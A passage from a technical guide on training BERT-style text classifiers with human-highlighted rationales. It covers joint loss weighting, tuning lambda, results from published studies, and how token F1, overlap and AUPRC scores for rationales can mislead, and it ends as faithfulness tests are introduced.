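J = (1/N) Σ (Cₙ + λ aₙ Rₙ).

The indicator aₙ is 1 if text n has rationale targets and 0 otherwise. A labeled review that nobody has highlighted therefore trains the encoder and the classification head but not the rationale head. For a normal post in a hate speech dataset, aₙ is 1 if the builder gives the post all-zero targets and 0 if the builder gives it no targets.

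The indicator can also depend on the model's own predictions. The main text of Qureshi and colleagues' paper applies the explanation loss to every harmful post, but the appendix applies it only to harmful posts that the model labels correctly. The second rule withholds the highlights for harmful posts that the model mislabels, where it most needs them, so the first rule looks like the better one to copy.

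When few texts have highlights, dividing by N shrinks the token loss. If 5% of texts have them, the token loss contributes on average a twentieth of what it would if every text did. Dividing by the number of highlighted texts in the batch restores its size but makes it erratic. With random batches of 32, about one in five would contain no highlighted text, and in a batch with only one, that text's token loss would have 32 times the weight of any single text's label loss (at λ = 1). Putting a fixed number of highlighted texts in every batch avoids both problems.

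### One training step on the restaurant review

Suppose training has just begun. The classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.60, so the classification loss is 0.51. The rationale head gives "cold" a probability of 0.30, "waiter" 0.40 and each of the other eleven words 0.23. With a class weight of 1, the token loss is 0.54. At λ = 1, J is 1.05.

The gradients are easy to follow by hand in a small example where each word's vector has two numbers and the classification head reads the plain average of the 13 vectors. (BERT's marker token instead combines information from the words using learned attention weights.) In this example, the classification head's weights for "negative" minus its weights for "positive" are d = (2, 0), and the rationale head's weights are v = (1, 1). The gradient of the classification loss with respect to each word's vector is −(1 − 0.60)d/13. The gradient of the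 token loss with respect to word i's vector is (pᵢ − tᵢ)v/13. Training moves each vector against its gradient, here with a learning rate of 1.3 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Word | Target | Move from the classification loss | Move from the token loss | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 1 | (0.08, 0) | (0.07, 0.07) | (0.15, 0.07) |
| waiter | 0 | (0.08, 0) | (−0.04, −0.04) | (0.04, −0.04) |

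The first number in each vector makes the review look negative. For "cold", both losses make the word stronger evidence for the label. For "waiter", the classification loss does the same because the word occurs in a negative review, but the token loss makes it weaker evidence because nobody highlighted it. At λ = 1, "waiter" still becomes more negative, but only half as fast as it would without the token loss. At λ = 2, its first number doesn't change, and at any higher λ the step makes "waiter" weaker evidence.

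The probability of "negative" rises to about 0.64 with or without the token loss, because the loss pushes some words up and others down, and these changes nearly cancel in the average. Accuracy could therefore stay the same while the label comes to depend on different words.

If v were (0, 1), the token loss would change only the second number of each vector, which the classification head ignores. The rationales would improve, but "waiter" would sway the label as much as before. So a lack of conflict doesn't show that the highlights are influencing the classifier.

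In a real model, all words share the encoder's weights θ, and training updates them using the sum of the two losses' gradients. A builder can compute each loss's gradient with respect to the last shared layer and take their dot product. A small gradient step on one loss also lowers the other if the dot product is positive, and raises it if the dot product is negative. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients gives a cosine between −1 and 1. Single batches are noisy, so it helps to average the cosine over many. Some conflict between the gradients is useful, since turning the classifier away from "waiter" requires it. Conflict does harm when the unmarked word is a good predictor that the annotator left out.

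### Finding a value for lambda

The sizes of the two losses don't reflect their importance. An untrained classifier starts at a loss of about 0.69 with two classes and 4.2 with 69 classes. An untrained rationale head starts at 0.69, or higher if a class weight enlarges the loss, so the builder should set that weight first. The loss for supervised attention varies even more. If the model spreads its attention evenly over the restaurant review, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the annotator's highlights is 1.47, but the mean squared difference is only 0.02. Matching the starting loss of a two-class classifier takes a λ of about 0.5 with the first measure and 35 with the second. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, found that the best λ for supervised attention differed greatly between loss functions and training set sizes, and they recommend tuning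 it for each task and dataset.

Loss values are only a rough guide to setting λ, because training follows gradients. Soft targets, for instance, give the token loss a minimum above zero, which raises its value without changing its gradient. A better method is to train for a few hundred steps at λ = 1, record the norm of each loss's gradient at the last shared layer, and divide the average for the classification loss by the average for the token loss. Setting λ to this ratio, λ₀, gives both losses about equal influence on the encoder.

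The search can then cover λ₀ times 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, plus a run at zero. Equal ratios make more sense than equal steps because doubling λ seldom matters much, while the best values for two datasets can differ a hundredfold. Qureshi and colleagues tried nine values from 0.001 to 10 and settled on 5 for HateXplain and 0.05 for BullySent, a set of about 6,400 social media posts that mix Hindi and English. They suggest that strong supervision hurts performance on noisier text. If the best value is at either end of the grid, the grid needs extending.

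Very large values of λ don't produce very large steps with Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it divides each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients. At 100 times λ₀, the token loss mostly determines the encoder's updates, and the classification loss has about 1% of the influence.

Qureshi and colleagues chose λ by F1 on held-out data, apparently for the labels. A team that intends to show the rationales needs to consider both outputs when choosing λ. One option is to train the λ = 0 classifier several times with different random seeds to see how much its accuracy varies, then choose the λ with the best rationale F1 among those whose accuracy stays within that range. Testing eight settings with three seeds each takes 24 training runs. If computing time is limited, one seed for every setting and three for the best two or three settings will probably be enough.

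### When the heads peak at different epochs

The two heads may perform best after different numbers of epochs, or passes through the training data. Suppose that over epochs 3, 4 and 5, accuracy on held-out reviews is 91.2%, 91.0% and 90.2%, while rationale F1 is 46, 50 and 52. If training stops at the lowest joint loss, the stopping point depends on λ, which determines which head the loss mostly reflects. Runs with different λ would then stop for different reasons. It is safer to save the model after every epoch and apply one rule to all runs, such as taking the best rationale F1 among epochs within half a point of peak accuracy, which selects epoch 4 in this example.

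If performance on the labels peaks much earlier than performance on the rationales, the builder can end joint training there, freeze everything except v and b, and continue training the rationale head alone, which leaves the predicted labels unchanged. The rationales are likely to peak first when only a few hundred texts have highlights, since the rationale head can then overfit early. Setting λ to zero for the remaining epochs doesn't preserve the head's performance, because the encoder keeps changing, so the head needs a short retraining on the final encoder.

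### Where to block gradients

If every λ in the grid lowers accuracy, a sensible fallback is to block the gradient between the rationale head and the encoder, so that the rationale loss trains the head but not the encoder. The classifier is then the same as one trained on labels alone, so the highlights can't make it better or worse. But the rationale head loses the benefit of an encoder that has adapted to it.

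Melamud and colleagues tested a different block in a model whose rationale probabilities help determine the label. They got better results when they stopped the classification loss from reaching the rationale head through those probabilities. Without this block, the classification loss can raise the rationale probability of any word that helps predict the label, including "waiter". The block makes v and b learn only from the highlights, though both losses still reach the encoder by other routes. They also tried attaching the rationale head to a middle layer of BERT, so that the token loss could not affect the layers above, but this did not improve the results.

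### Gains from a few hundred texts

Their experiments give the most encouraging evidence that highlights can improve the labels. Both losses were plain cross-entropy, and λ was 1. Because the computation BERT needs grows with the square of a text's length, they ran it on each sentence separately and averaged the sentence vectors. In the simple version, the rationale head only shares the encoder. The main version also weights each sentence vector by the average rationale probability in that sentence.

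The model classified film reviews and aviation safety reports. For the safety reports, it had to decide whether a lack of proficiency or the physical environment had caused the incident. Melamud and colleagues drew each training set at random 30 times and averaged the accuracies. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50 percent.

| Training texts | Film reviews, labels only | Film reviews, with highlights | Aviation, labels only | Aviation, with highlights |
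|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58.5 | 58.4 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| 60 | 70.7 | 81.6 | 65.6 | 69.5 |
| 200 | 83.8 | 90.9 | 72.2 | 78.3 |
| 400 (380 for aviation) | 86.2 | 92.2 | 72.8 | 81.0 |

BERT learns very little from 20 texts, and adding highlights doesn't help. A much simpler classifier did better, reaching 75.9% with 20 film reviews. It averages word vectors, giving more weight to words that resemble the highlighted ones.

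Melamud and colleagues cite the 2007 film review project's finding that highlighting roughly doubled annotation time. By that estimate, 200 highlighted reviews take about as long to annotate as 400 reviews with only labels, and they still produced the better classifier (90.9% against 86.2%). The same pattern appears in the aviation reports.

These figures are for the main version, in which the rationale can influence the label. Melamud and colleagues report results for the simple version only on the development reviews, which they used for tuning. On those reviews, both versions beat the label-only models by up to ten points, and the main version was more reliable. This fits poorly with the comparison by Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, in which a parallel tagger trained on 600 to 1,200 reviews changed accuracy by between −0.3 and 1.4 points. Melamud and colleagues' smaller training sets may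 explain part of the difference, but the two set-ups differ in too many ways to be sure.

### A sweep from 0.001 to 100

Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu (2022), in *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT*, varied λ over five orders of magnitude. They supervised the last layer's attention weights rather than a separate rationale head, so their results are only indirect evidence about such a head. Subgroup AUC, their main measure of bias, shows how well the model separates toxic from normal posts among those that mention a particular community. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance.

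| λ | Label accuracy | Token F1 | Subgroup AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.669 | 0.445 | 0.814 |
| 1 | 0.686 | 0.554 | 0.788 |
| 10 | 0.685 | 0.553 | 0.765 |
| 100 | 0.689 | 0.567 | 0.761 |

Most of the improvement comes as λ rises from 0.001 to 1, and Mehra and colleagues tested no values in between. Raising λ from 1 to 100 adds only 0.003 to accuracy and 0.013 to token F1, while the bias measure keeps getting worse. On these figures, a λ of 1 looks better than 100, and a value near 0.1 might be better still. They report no repeated runs, so the smaller differences could easily be chance.

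The loss on the bias measure is worrying for a moderation system. It may have happened because annotators often highlight slurs and group names, so stronger supervision teaches the classifier to react to those words even in harmless posts. Mehra and colleagues tried hiding community names during training, but at λ = 100 subgroup AUC fell further, to 0.730.

They also tried two alternatives to averaging the annotators' marks. The strict target keeps a word only if every annotator marked it, and the lenient one (the union target) keeps a word if any annotator did. At λ = 100, accuracy was 0.700 with strict targets, 0.680 with lenient ones and 0.689 with the original average. Both alternatives brought subgroup AUC back up to about 0.795.

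It is unclear whether strict and lenient targets improve the rationales, because Mehra and colleagues report two different token F1 scores for the same baseline. That baseline, the averaged target at λ = 100, scores 0.567 in the sweep but 0.411 in the comparison of targets, although its bias scores are identical in both places. Strict targets score 0.535 and lenient ones 0.556. Mehra and colleagues describe large improvements in explanation quality, but this holds only against the lower baseline score, and both alternatives are slightly worse than the higher one.

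### Trading accuracy for plausibility

In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Lucas Resck and colleagues looked for the full range of trade-offs between performance and plausibility instead of one best model. They added a second loss rather than a rationale head. This loss trains the classifier to score the correct class higher when given only the human-highlighted words than when given random words from the same text. An algorithm chose the weights of the two losses so that the resulting models covered that range well. They measured plausibility by how closely LIME's word scores agreed with the human highlights, on a scale of 0 to 100.

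One study found that the label and rationale losses conflicted on the training data, but accuracy fell only slightly in practice. For a compact version of BERT on HateXplain without its offensive class, the most plausible of 30 models gained 1.1 points of agreement and lost 0.8 points of accuracy, from 84.8%. About half of the texts already had perfect explanations, and agreement on the rest rose by 3.3 points.

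Resck and colleagues then picked one compromise between accuracy and agreement for each of nine combinations of model and dataset. In eight of them, accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +0.6 points and agreement rose by 0.4 to 2.5. In the ninth, a simple model based on word counts lost 9.4 points of accuracy on HateXplain and gained 7.0 in agreement. The researchers chose these models by eye from curves drawn on the test data, so the results probably look slightly better than they should. The chosen weights are equivalent to a λ from 0.6 to 500, which is another reason to search a wide range.

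The gains may be small because only the classification layer learned from the highlights, while the encoder stayed fixed. Fixing the encoder meant that the search took little compute and that the algorithm could work, since it needs losses with a single lowest point. Training the encoder jointly doesn't give such losses, so it requires a full training run for each λ tried.

### A clinical dataset where the head did harm

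Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) used far more data in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text*. Their models read cancer pathology reports and predicted where in the body the cancer had started, choosing among 69 sites. In preliminary tests with about 90,000 training reports, adding a parallel rationale head at λ = 0.25 left accuracy at 0.881 but lowered macro-F1 from 0.547 to 0.525. Macro-F1 counts every site equally, however few reports it has, so the drop presumably came from the rare cancers.

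The result is weaker evidence against rationale heads in general for two reasons. Metzner and colleagues tried only λ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the lowest worked best, so a smaller λ might have done no harm. Their targets were also noisy because preprocessing had lost the positions of the highlights, so the researchers marked every occurrence of a highlighted phrase in the report. About 17% of the training highlights are only one or two words long. If a specialist highlighted "breast" in the diagnosis, the target would also include "breast" in the patient's history.

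For the main experiments, Metzner and colleagues dropped the head and added the highlighted passages to the training data as separate short texts. This raised accuracy from 0.885 to 0.888 and macro-F1 from 0.567 to 0.571. Adding the same number of newly labeled reports raised them to 0.903 and 0.611. A second, more complex model gained more from the highlights, but additional reports still helped it more. They recommend labeling more documents if accuracy is the goal. However, they matched the number of added texts, not annotation time, so the advantage of new reports would be smaller if a report takes much longer to annotate than a highlight.

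Another of their tests suggests why the highlights added so little. A classifier trained on reports with the highlighted passages removed still reached an accuracy of 0.881 on complete reports. The highlights cover only about 4% of the text, and the rest apparently contained enough evidence for the classifier to learn the labels.

### Random words as a control

An accuracy gain from training on highlights doesn't prove that the choice of words mattered. Herrewijnen and colleagues trained BERT and a newer encoder, DeBERTa, with attention supervised by either human highlights or the same number of random words, drawn from outside the highlights where possible. Supervision helped most with 100 or 200 training texts, but random words often helped about as much as human highlights.

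Their explanation is that an extra training target adds noise, which stops the model from memorising its training texts. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that a model could fit them only by memorising. The ordinary models started to overfit after 70 to 100 steps. The models with supervised attention did not, whether people had chosen the attention targets or the targets were random.

Human highlights helped more when the training data contained a misleading cue. Herrewijnen and colleagues altered some of 500 film reviews, changing sentence endings to exclamation marks in positive reviews and to question marks in negative ones. With 75% of the reviews altered, ordinary BERT scored an F1 of 0.55 on unaltered test reviews. Supervision with human highlights (using the mean squared difference) raised this to 0.83, while supervision with random words raised it only to 0.57. Most annotators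 would never highlight a question mark as the reason for a label, so the highlights gave the model information that was missing from the labels.

However, the same BERT model scored 0.01 on test reviews with the punctuation cue reversed, so it still followed the punctuation whenever it was there. DeBERTa did somewhat better on these reviews, with a best score of 0.45, compared with 0.31 when random words were highlighted and 0.05 without supervision. The loss that produced this score only requires highlighted words to outrank the others, and it lowered the score on unaltered reviews from 0.88 to 0.69. With the mean absolute difference as the loss, DeBERTa scored 0.94 on unaltered reviews. It scored 0.37 on reversed ones, compared with 0.20 when trained on random highlights. Higher values of λ improved the scores on reversed reviews when the model was trained on human highlights but not when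 it was trained on random ones.

Qureshi and colleagues report gains that need the same control. They supervised four kinds of word scores, including attention and LIME, and compared each with an ordinary classifier. Label F1 went from 0.82 to 0.82–0.84 on HateXplain and from 0.83 to 0.84–0.85 on BullySent. Gains of up to two points could come from the highlights, from the noise effect, or from selecting among nine values of λ for each supervised model when the baseline had only one setting. Anyone repeating such a test can add a run that marks the same number of words in each text but picks them at random, which requires no extra annotation.

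### When to expect better labels

Highlights help when labels alone don't show which words matter. In a set of 60 reviews, half of them negative, a neutral word that occurs in five reviews has about a 1 in 32 chance of occurring only in negative ones. If a thousand neutral words each occur in five reviews, about 30 of them will look like perfect evidence of a negative review. Annotators rule out many of these by highlighting words like "cold" and skipping words like "waiter". With 90,000 texts, most of these coincidences disappear even without highlights, which fits the contrast between the film reviews and the pathology reports.

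More data doesn't remove a systematic cue, such as the altered punctuation, or "waiter" in a city where only unhappy customers mention the staff. An ordinary test set usually contains the same cue, so the benefit of removing it shows up only on texts from elsewhere. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *ER-TEST*. They trained sentiment classifiers on short snippets from film reviews, using highlights to supervise a gradient-based score for each word. With their most consistent loss function, accuracy on the same kind of snippets was 94.1% with highlights and 94.2% without. Highlights raised accuracy from 90.7% to 92.0% on Amazon product reviews, from 92.1% to 94.6% on Yelp reviews, and from 89.8% to 95.5% on long film reviews. The last gain is the least certain, because the baseline's results there had a standard deviation of 6.8 points over three runs.

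Joshi and colleagues also timed 178 crowd workers. Labeling a text took 141 seconds on average, highlighting one that already had a label took 110, and doing both took 263. Starting from 1,000 labeled texts, about half an hour of highlighting improved accuracy on unfamiliar datasets as much as 24 hours of labeling new texts. The benefit of highlighting existing texts levelled off as the annotation budget grew. With more time, adding new texts with both labels and highlights worked better than adding new texts with labels alone. A team that expects to use its classifier on unfamiliar text should therefore highlight some of its labeled texts before labeling more.

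All of these gains on unfamiliar text come from supervising scores derived from the classifier's own computation, so a parallel rationale head may not bring the same benefit. The few direct tests of that design found a gain on small sets of film reviews, almost none on larger ones, and a loss on pathology reports. A team that adds a parallel head to show people rationales should plan for unchanged accuracy and check the rare classes separately before release.

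## Scoring the marked words against human annotations

Most researchers measure plausibility with scores from the benchmark in *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019). Earlier projects had each used their own data and measures, so nobody could compare their results. DeYoung and colleagues put seven datasets with human highlights, including film reviews, FEVER and MultiRC, into one format and published code for scoring the words that a model marks. They don't claim that their scores are the best possible, and they call their ranking a "results board" because they don't want any single score to decide it.

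### Three scores on one review

Suppose a rationale head, weaker than the one in the running example, marks "was", "cold" and "ignored" in "The food was cold and the waiter ignored us". The annotator highlighted "cold", "ignored" and "us". Two of the three marked words are right, so precision is 2/3. The head found two of the three highlighted words, so recall is also 2/3. Token F1 combines the two:

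F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2/3.

The overlap, also called intersection over union, is the number of shared words divided by the number of words marked or highlighted. Here it is 2/4, or 0.5. Overlap F1 is based on how many passages match. ERASER counts a marked passage as matching a highlighted one if their overlap is more than 0.5. Precision is the share of marked passages with a match, and recall is the share of highlighted passages with a match.

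In the restaurant review, the head's "was cold" overlaps the annotator's "cold" by 1/2, and its "ignored" overlaps "ignored us" by 1/2. Overlap F1 is therefore 0 if a match needs more than 0.5, and 1 if the code accepts 0.5 or more. Comparing the two rationales as whole sets of words gives the same two possible scores. Overlaps of exactly one half are common in short rationales, so anyone reusing scoring code should check whether it tests for ">" or "≥".

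When the comparison covers a whole text at once, overlap adds nothing to token F1, because F1 = 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap). An overlap of 0.5 always means an F1 of 2/3. (*Disagreeing Rationales* gives this formula as its definition of overlap F1, but its two scores differ, so it presumably used a threshold as well.)

The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) needs no cut-off. It uses the head's probabilities, which might be 0.9 for "cold", 0.7 for "was", 0.6 for "ignored", 0.4 for "us" and less for everything else. Lowering the cut-off one word at a time gives these points:

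| Words marked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| cold | 1 | 1/3 |
| cold, was | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| cold, was, ignored | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| cold, was, ignored, us | 3/4 | 1 |

ferret, a software library whose scoring code follows ERASER, joins such points with straight lines, starting from a precision of 1 at a recall of 0. The area is 0.76. Another common method averages the precision at each highlighted word, which gives 0.81.

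Joining the points on the curve with straight lines inflates the area when scores are tied. A head that gives all thirteen words the same probability doesn't rank them, but its curve is a single line from a precision of 1 down to 3/13, with an area of 0.62. This may have happened in ERASER's results. On long articles about clinical trials, attention weights scored 0.506, gradients 0.016 and random scores 0.014. Tied scores would give about (1 + 0.014)/2, or 0.507. The attention weights did no better than random scores on the faithfulness tests for the same articles, so they probably didn't identify the evidence.

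### Supervised Rational Attention

The highest published overlap scores on HateXplain come from Supervised Rational Attention, the method of Eilertsen and colleagues. It trains one of BERT's 144 sets of attention weights to match human highlights. Let aᵢ be the weight with which the marker token draws on token i, rescaled to add up to 1 over the text, and let rᵢ be 1 for highlighted tokens and 0 for others. For a text of n tokens, the attention loss is

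L = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ)².

The attention weights add up to 1, but the targets add up to the number of highlighted tokens, so the loss can't reach zero when more than one token is highlighted. For the thirteen words of the restaurant review, equal attention gives a loss of 0.20, and the best possible attention, a third on each highlighted word, still gives 0.10.

The joint objective adds this loss, multiplied by 10, to the classification loss. The added loss applies only to offensive and hateful posts that have highlights, and its targets keep each token that at least half the annotators marked. Eilertsen and colleagues trained for five epochs on their own random split of the data and averaged five runs. They tried weights from six layers, and all twelve sets of weights within one layer, and got nearly the same results.

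All the models below use attention weights as their rationale.

| Model | Label macro-F1 | Overlap F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | 0.674 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 |
| BERT, earlier supervised attention | 0.687 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 |
| Recurrent network, supervised attention | 0.629 | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.841 |
| BERT, masked rationale prediction | 0.699 | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
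| Supervised Rational Attention | 0.682 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |

The new model's overlap F1 is 2.4 times the best earlier figure, and its macro-F1 is less than two points below that of the best classifier. But its AUPRC is lower than that of plain BERT, which was not trained on human highlights. If the new model ranks words no better than BERT, much of its lead in overlap F1 must come from the threshold for marking a word, and Eilertsen and colleagues don't state how they set it.

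Their own runs without attention supervision support the same conclusion. Plain BERT has a token F1 of 0.497 in the table, a figure taken from earlier work, but scores only 0.122 in their set-up. Their unsupervised Portuguese model scores exactly zero. A rule such as "mark the top five words" would sometimes pick a highlighted word, so they presumably used a threshold that unsupervised attention rarely passes. They also read the weights from a different layer than the earlier work did. The improvement from 0.122 to 0.651 shows that the training works as intended, but the comparison with 0.222 is much weaker evidence.

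Multiplying the attention loss by only 0.05 instead of 10 was enough to give a token F1 of 0.540, and a multiplier of 100 gave 0.678. Label macro-F1 stayed between 0.669 and 0.694 across all multipliers, with no clear trend.

The fairness results are mixed. Eilertsen and colleagues' model had a subgroup AUC (toxic against normal posts about one community) of 0.714, compared with 0.762 for plain BERT and 0.815 for masked rationale prediction. It scored 0.718 at telling normal posts about a community from toxic posts about anything else, against 0.709 for BERT and 0.748 for masked rationale prediction. At telling toxic posts about a community from other normal posts, it scored 0.835, against 0.757 and 0.854. Eilertsen and colleagues credit the highlights with this last improvement over BERT, but their model already scored 0.817 without them. On the Portuguese comments, subgroup AUC fell from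 0.901 without supervision to 0.846 with the strongest supervision. They describe fairness on these comments as stable, but they quote the English figures.

On HateXplain, faithfulness was no better than plain BERT's when measured by removing the marked words (comprehensiveness was 0.417, against 0.447 for plain BERT). It was better on sufficiency, where lower is better, at −0.013 against 0.057.

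On HateBRXplain, SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, did about as well as Supervised Rational Attention. Applied to PTT5, a Portuguese language model, SHAP scored an overlap F1 of 0.740 and a token F1 of 0.736, compared with 0.716 and 0.745 for the supervised method. PTT5 had apparently learned from labels alone, so training on human highlights may not be needed to get plausible rationales on this dataset.

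### Masked rationale prediction

*Why Is It Hate Speech?* (Kim, Lee and Sohn, 2022) trains the model to predict the highlights before training it on the labels. Each token gets an extra input vector that shows whether annotators highlighted it. The program blanks half of these vectors at random, and the model predicts the missing marks from the words and the remaining marks. In the restaurant review, the input might show that "cold" and "us" are highlighted and "food" is not, and the model would have to predict whether "waiter" and "ignored" are. Afterwards, Kim and colleagues discard the layer that predicts marks, keep the encoder, and train it on the labels.

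The discarded layer is a rationale head, and training it with all the marks blanked is ordinary token classification. The finished classifier lacks this head, so Kim and colleagues scored its last-layer attention and LIME instead. Compared with plain BERT, label macro-F1 rose from 0.674 to 0.699 and subgroup AUC from 0.762 to 0.815, but token F1 for attention rose only from 0.497 to 0.504. As a control, they pretrained BERT to predict masked words in the same posts. This gave a macro-F1 of 0.675, so the improvement doesn't seem to come just from extra training.

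This makes the gap between 0.141 and 0.539 in overlap F1 less surprising. Eilertsen and colleagues scored weights they had trained to match highlights, while Kim and colleagues scored weights without that target, after a second training stage that didn't use highlights. Kim and colleagues don't report how the discarded layer scores on ERASER's measures, which would be more useful to someone building a rationale head.

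### How the cut-off and the averaging change the score

The better head from the running example gets a token F1 of 1 with a cut-off of 0.5. If the scoring code marks the top five words instead, it adds "waiter" and "food", and F1 drops to 0.75 even though the head is unchanged.

Published cut-offs differ. Kim and colleagues describe a cut-off of 0.5 for plausibility and the top five tokens for removal tests. Attention weights add up to 1, so at most one token per post could pass 0.5. That is hard to reconcile with their token F1 of 0.504, since annotators highlight 5.5 tokens on average. They may have rescaled the weights first. DeYoung and colleagues needed a fixed set of words for their faithfulness tests, so they took as many as people highlight on average in that dataset. For a rationale head, it is sensible to choose each model's cut-off on held-out texts, using the same procedure for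 every model, and keep it fixed during testing.

Baseline figures copied from older papers reflect those papers' scoring choices. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, the results for masked rationale prediction with majority targets are identical to those Kim and colleagues published. The sharp rise in overlap F1 under union targets may therefore come partly from different scoring code.

The F1 score also depends on how results are averaged across texts. Suppose the head marks both highlighted words in one post and five of the twenty in another, and marks no other words in either. The F1 scores are 1 and 0.4, which average 0.70. Pooling the counts gives 0.48, because the second post has most of the highlighted words. Combining the mean precision (1) with the mean recall (0.625) gives 0.77. ferret offers both the per-text mean and the pooled score. Eilertsen and colleagues report a precision of 0.937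 and a recall of 0.579 on HateXplain, which combine to 0.716, so their token F1 of 0.651 looks like a mean over texts.

### Texts that the scores leave out or treat too kindly

HateXplain's evaluation discards normal posts, which have no highlights, according to a 2022 TU Wien presentation on running the ERASER code. A head can therefore mark words in every normal post without lowering its score.

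Scoring only the toxic posts can substantially overstate a head's precision. Suppose a head marks five words per toxic post, four of them correctly, for a precision of 0.80. About 41% of HateXplain's posts are normal, and if the head also marks one word in each of those, its precision over all posts falls to about 0.70. Including normal posts in a per-text average doesn't fix this, because F1 has no natural value when a post has no annotated words. In ferret, the overlap is 0 when both rationales are empty, so a head that correctly marks nothing gets the worst possible score. It is better to report separately the share of normal posts in which the head marks any words.

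When the predicted label is wrong, a parallel head can still get a perfect plausibility score for marking words that contradict that label. Wrong labels are common on HateXplain, where Eilertsen and colleagues count 597 among 1,922 test posts. One of their examples is a post that compares refugees to rabid foxes. The model's attention concentrates on the words that annotators had highlighted, which the paper presents as a success, but the model labels the post offensive when the annotators chose hate speech.

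Some of the model's apparent labeling errors may come from errors in the dataset. Two researchers reviewed the posts where the model disagreed with the dataset's label and attributed 335 of the disagreements to problems with the original annotation. Removing these posts raised macro-F1 from 0.682 to 0.796, but overlap F1 only from 0.539 to 0.561. Because the researchers reviewed only disagreements, removing some of them was practically bound to improve the label scores.

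When the head receives the predicted label, a wrong label lowers plausibility instead, because the head marks words that support that label. Scoring correctly and incorrectly classified texts separately makes both designs easier to judge.

### Human agreement as a ceiling

A token F1 of 0.65 is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do. DeYoung and colleagues compare annotators with a reference rationale, often a majority vote, and report F1 scores from 0.617 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, to 0.871 on FEVER. A head that scores 0.65 would be near human level on BoolQ but well below it on FEVER.

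The ceiling can depend heavily on how it is calculated. The three people who highlighted the restaurant review earlier score 1, 2/3 and 2/3 against their majority vote, a mean of 0.78, but they average only 0.56 against each other. The majority figure is inflated because each annotator helped to produce the vote. The film reviews in ERASER had two annotators, whose average recall was 0.989 and precision 0.693. Such high recall with lower precision would follow almost automatically if the "majority" was the set of words that both had marked.

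The head that marks "was", "cold" and "ignored" scores 0.67 against the majority, below the human figure. Its average score against the three individual annotators is 0.56, the same as the human level, although no person would give "was" as a reason. Human agreement is therefore a reasonable upper limit for a score, but a head that reaches it may still make mistakes that people wouldn't.

A model can match the annotators' majority vote more closely than the annotators match each other, because a majority vote is easier to predict than any one person's choices. In HateXplain, the words that annotators marked overlap by 0.35 on average, equivalent to an F1 of about 0.52, while Supervised Rational Attention scores 0.651. The higher score doesn't mean that the model explains hate speech better than people do.

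Incomplete highlights also lower scores, because a head loses precision when it marks a valid reason that no annotator highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues paid for complete highlights on the test texts of some datasets, and a project with a small budget should probably pay for those first.

### Baselines and a reporting checklist

Some published scores look poor compared with those of very simple rules. HateXplain's annotators highlighted about 5.5 of the 23 tokens in an average toxic post. Marking every token gives a precision of 0.24, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.39. The earlier supervised BERT had an F1 of 0.411, and LIME on a plain recurrent network had 0.361. Randomly marking as many tokens as the annotators did gives an F1 of about 0.24.

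Random scores are just as useful for judging AUPRC. On CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with short texts, DeYoung and colleagues got 0.594 from random scores, 0.606 from attention and 0.544 from LIME, so attention was only slightly better than random and LIME was worse.

A fixed word list is a harder baseline to beat. It marks a word wherever it appears if annotators highlighted more than a chosen share of that word's occurrences in the training texts. Kim and colleagues observe that highlights in openly hateful posts tend to centre on abusive words, which such a list would catch. In posts without abusive words, highlights tend to spread across the sentence, and the list should do much worse. Neither they nor Eilertsen and colleagues include this baseline, so it is hard to tell how much their models use context when choosing words, or whether a list would do just as well.

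A report on a rationale head should include:

- the cut-off, how the builder chose it, and whether every model in the comparison was scored with the same code on the same texts
- whether overlap compares passages or whole rationales, and whether exactly 0.5 counts as a match
- precision, recall and the number of marked words per highlighted word, with F1 averaged per text or pooled
- the share of texts without human highlights in which the head marks something
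- separate scores for texts with right and wrong predicted labels
- agreement between annotators, calculated with the same code and against the same targets as the head's score
- scores for marking every word, the same number of random words, and words from a fixed list.

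## Testing whether the marked words drive the label

Finding out what the label depends on requires changing the text and seeing what happens to the label. Plausibility scores can't show whether the classifier uses the marked words, because the token loss trains the head only to match people's highlights.

### Keeping faithfulness apart from plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. They also want testers to leave the correct labels out of the test. A method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones, and correct labels bring in people's ideas of what the model ought to have done.

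They don't accept better decisions by users as evidence either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would doubt the answers with highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, existing tests rest on three assumptions, whose validity they leave open:

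- Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a faithful method should explain them alike. Parallel heads break this rule easily, since replacing the rationale head changes the rationales but no labels.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar texts reasons similarly about them, so the explanations should be similar too.
- Some words matter more than others, and each word contributes independently. Removing the important words should therefore change the prediction.

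Words don't really contribute independently. In "not cold", the effect of "cold" depends on "not". Tests that remove words are therefore approximate at best.

This is one reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Another is that an explanation is much simpler than the computation it describes, so it must lose information. Critics can therefore always find a text on which it misleads. Jacovi and Goldberg consider such counterexamples unproductive. They would rather know for which models, tasks and kinds of text a method is faithful enough to be useful. A rationale head might be faithful on short complaints but much less so on sarcastic reviews, and a single average would hide the difference.

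### Removing the marked words, then keeping only them

The two standard scores come from the ERASER benchmark. Let m(x) be the probability that the classifier gives its predicted label on the full text x, and let r be the marked words. Then

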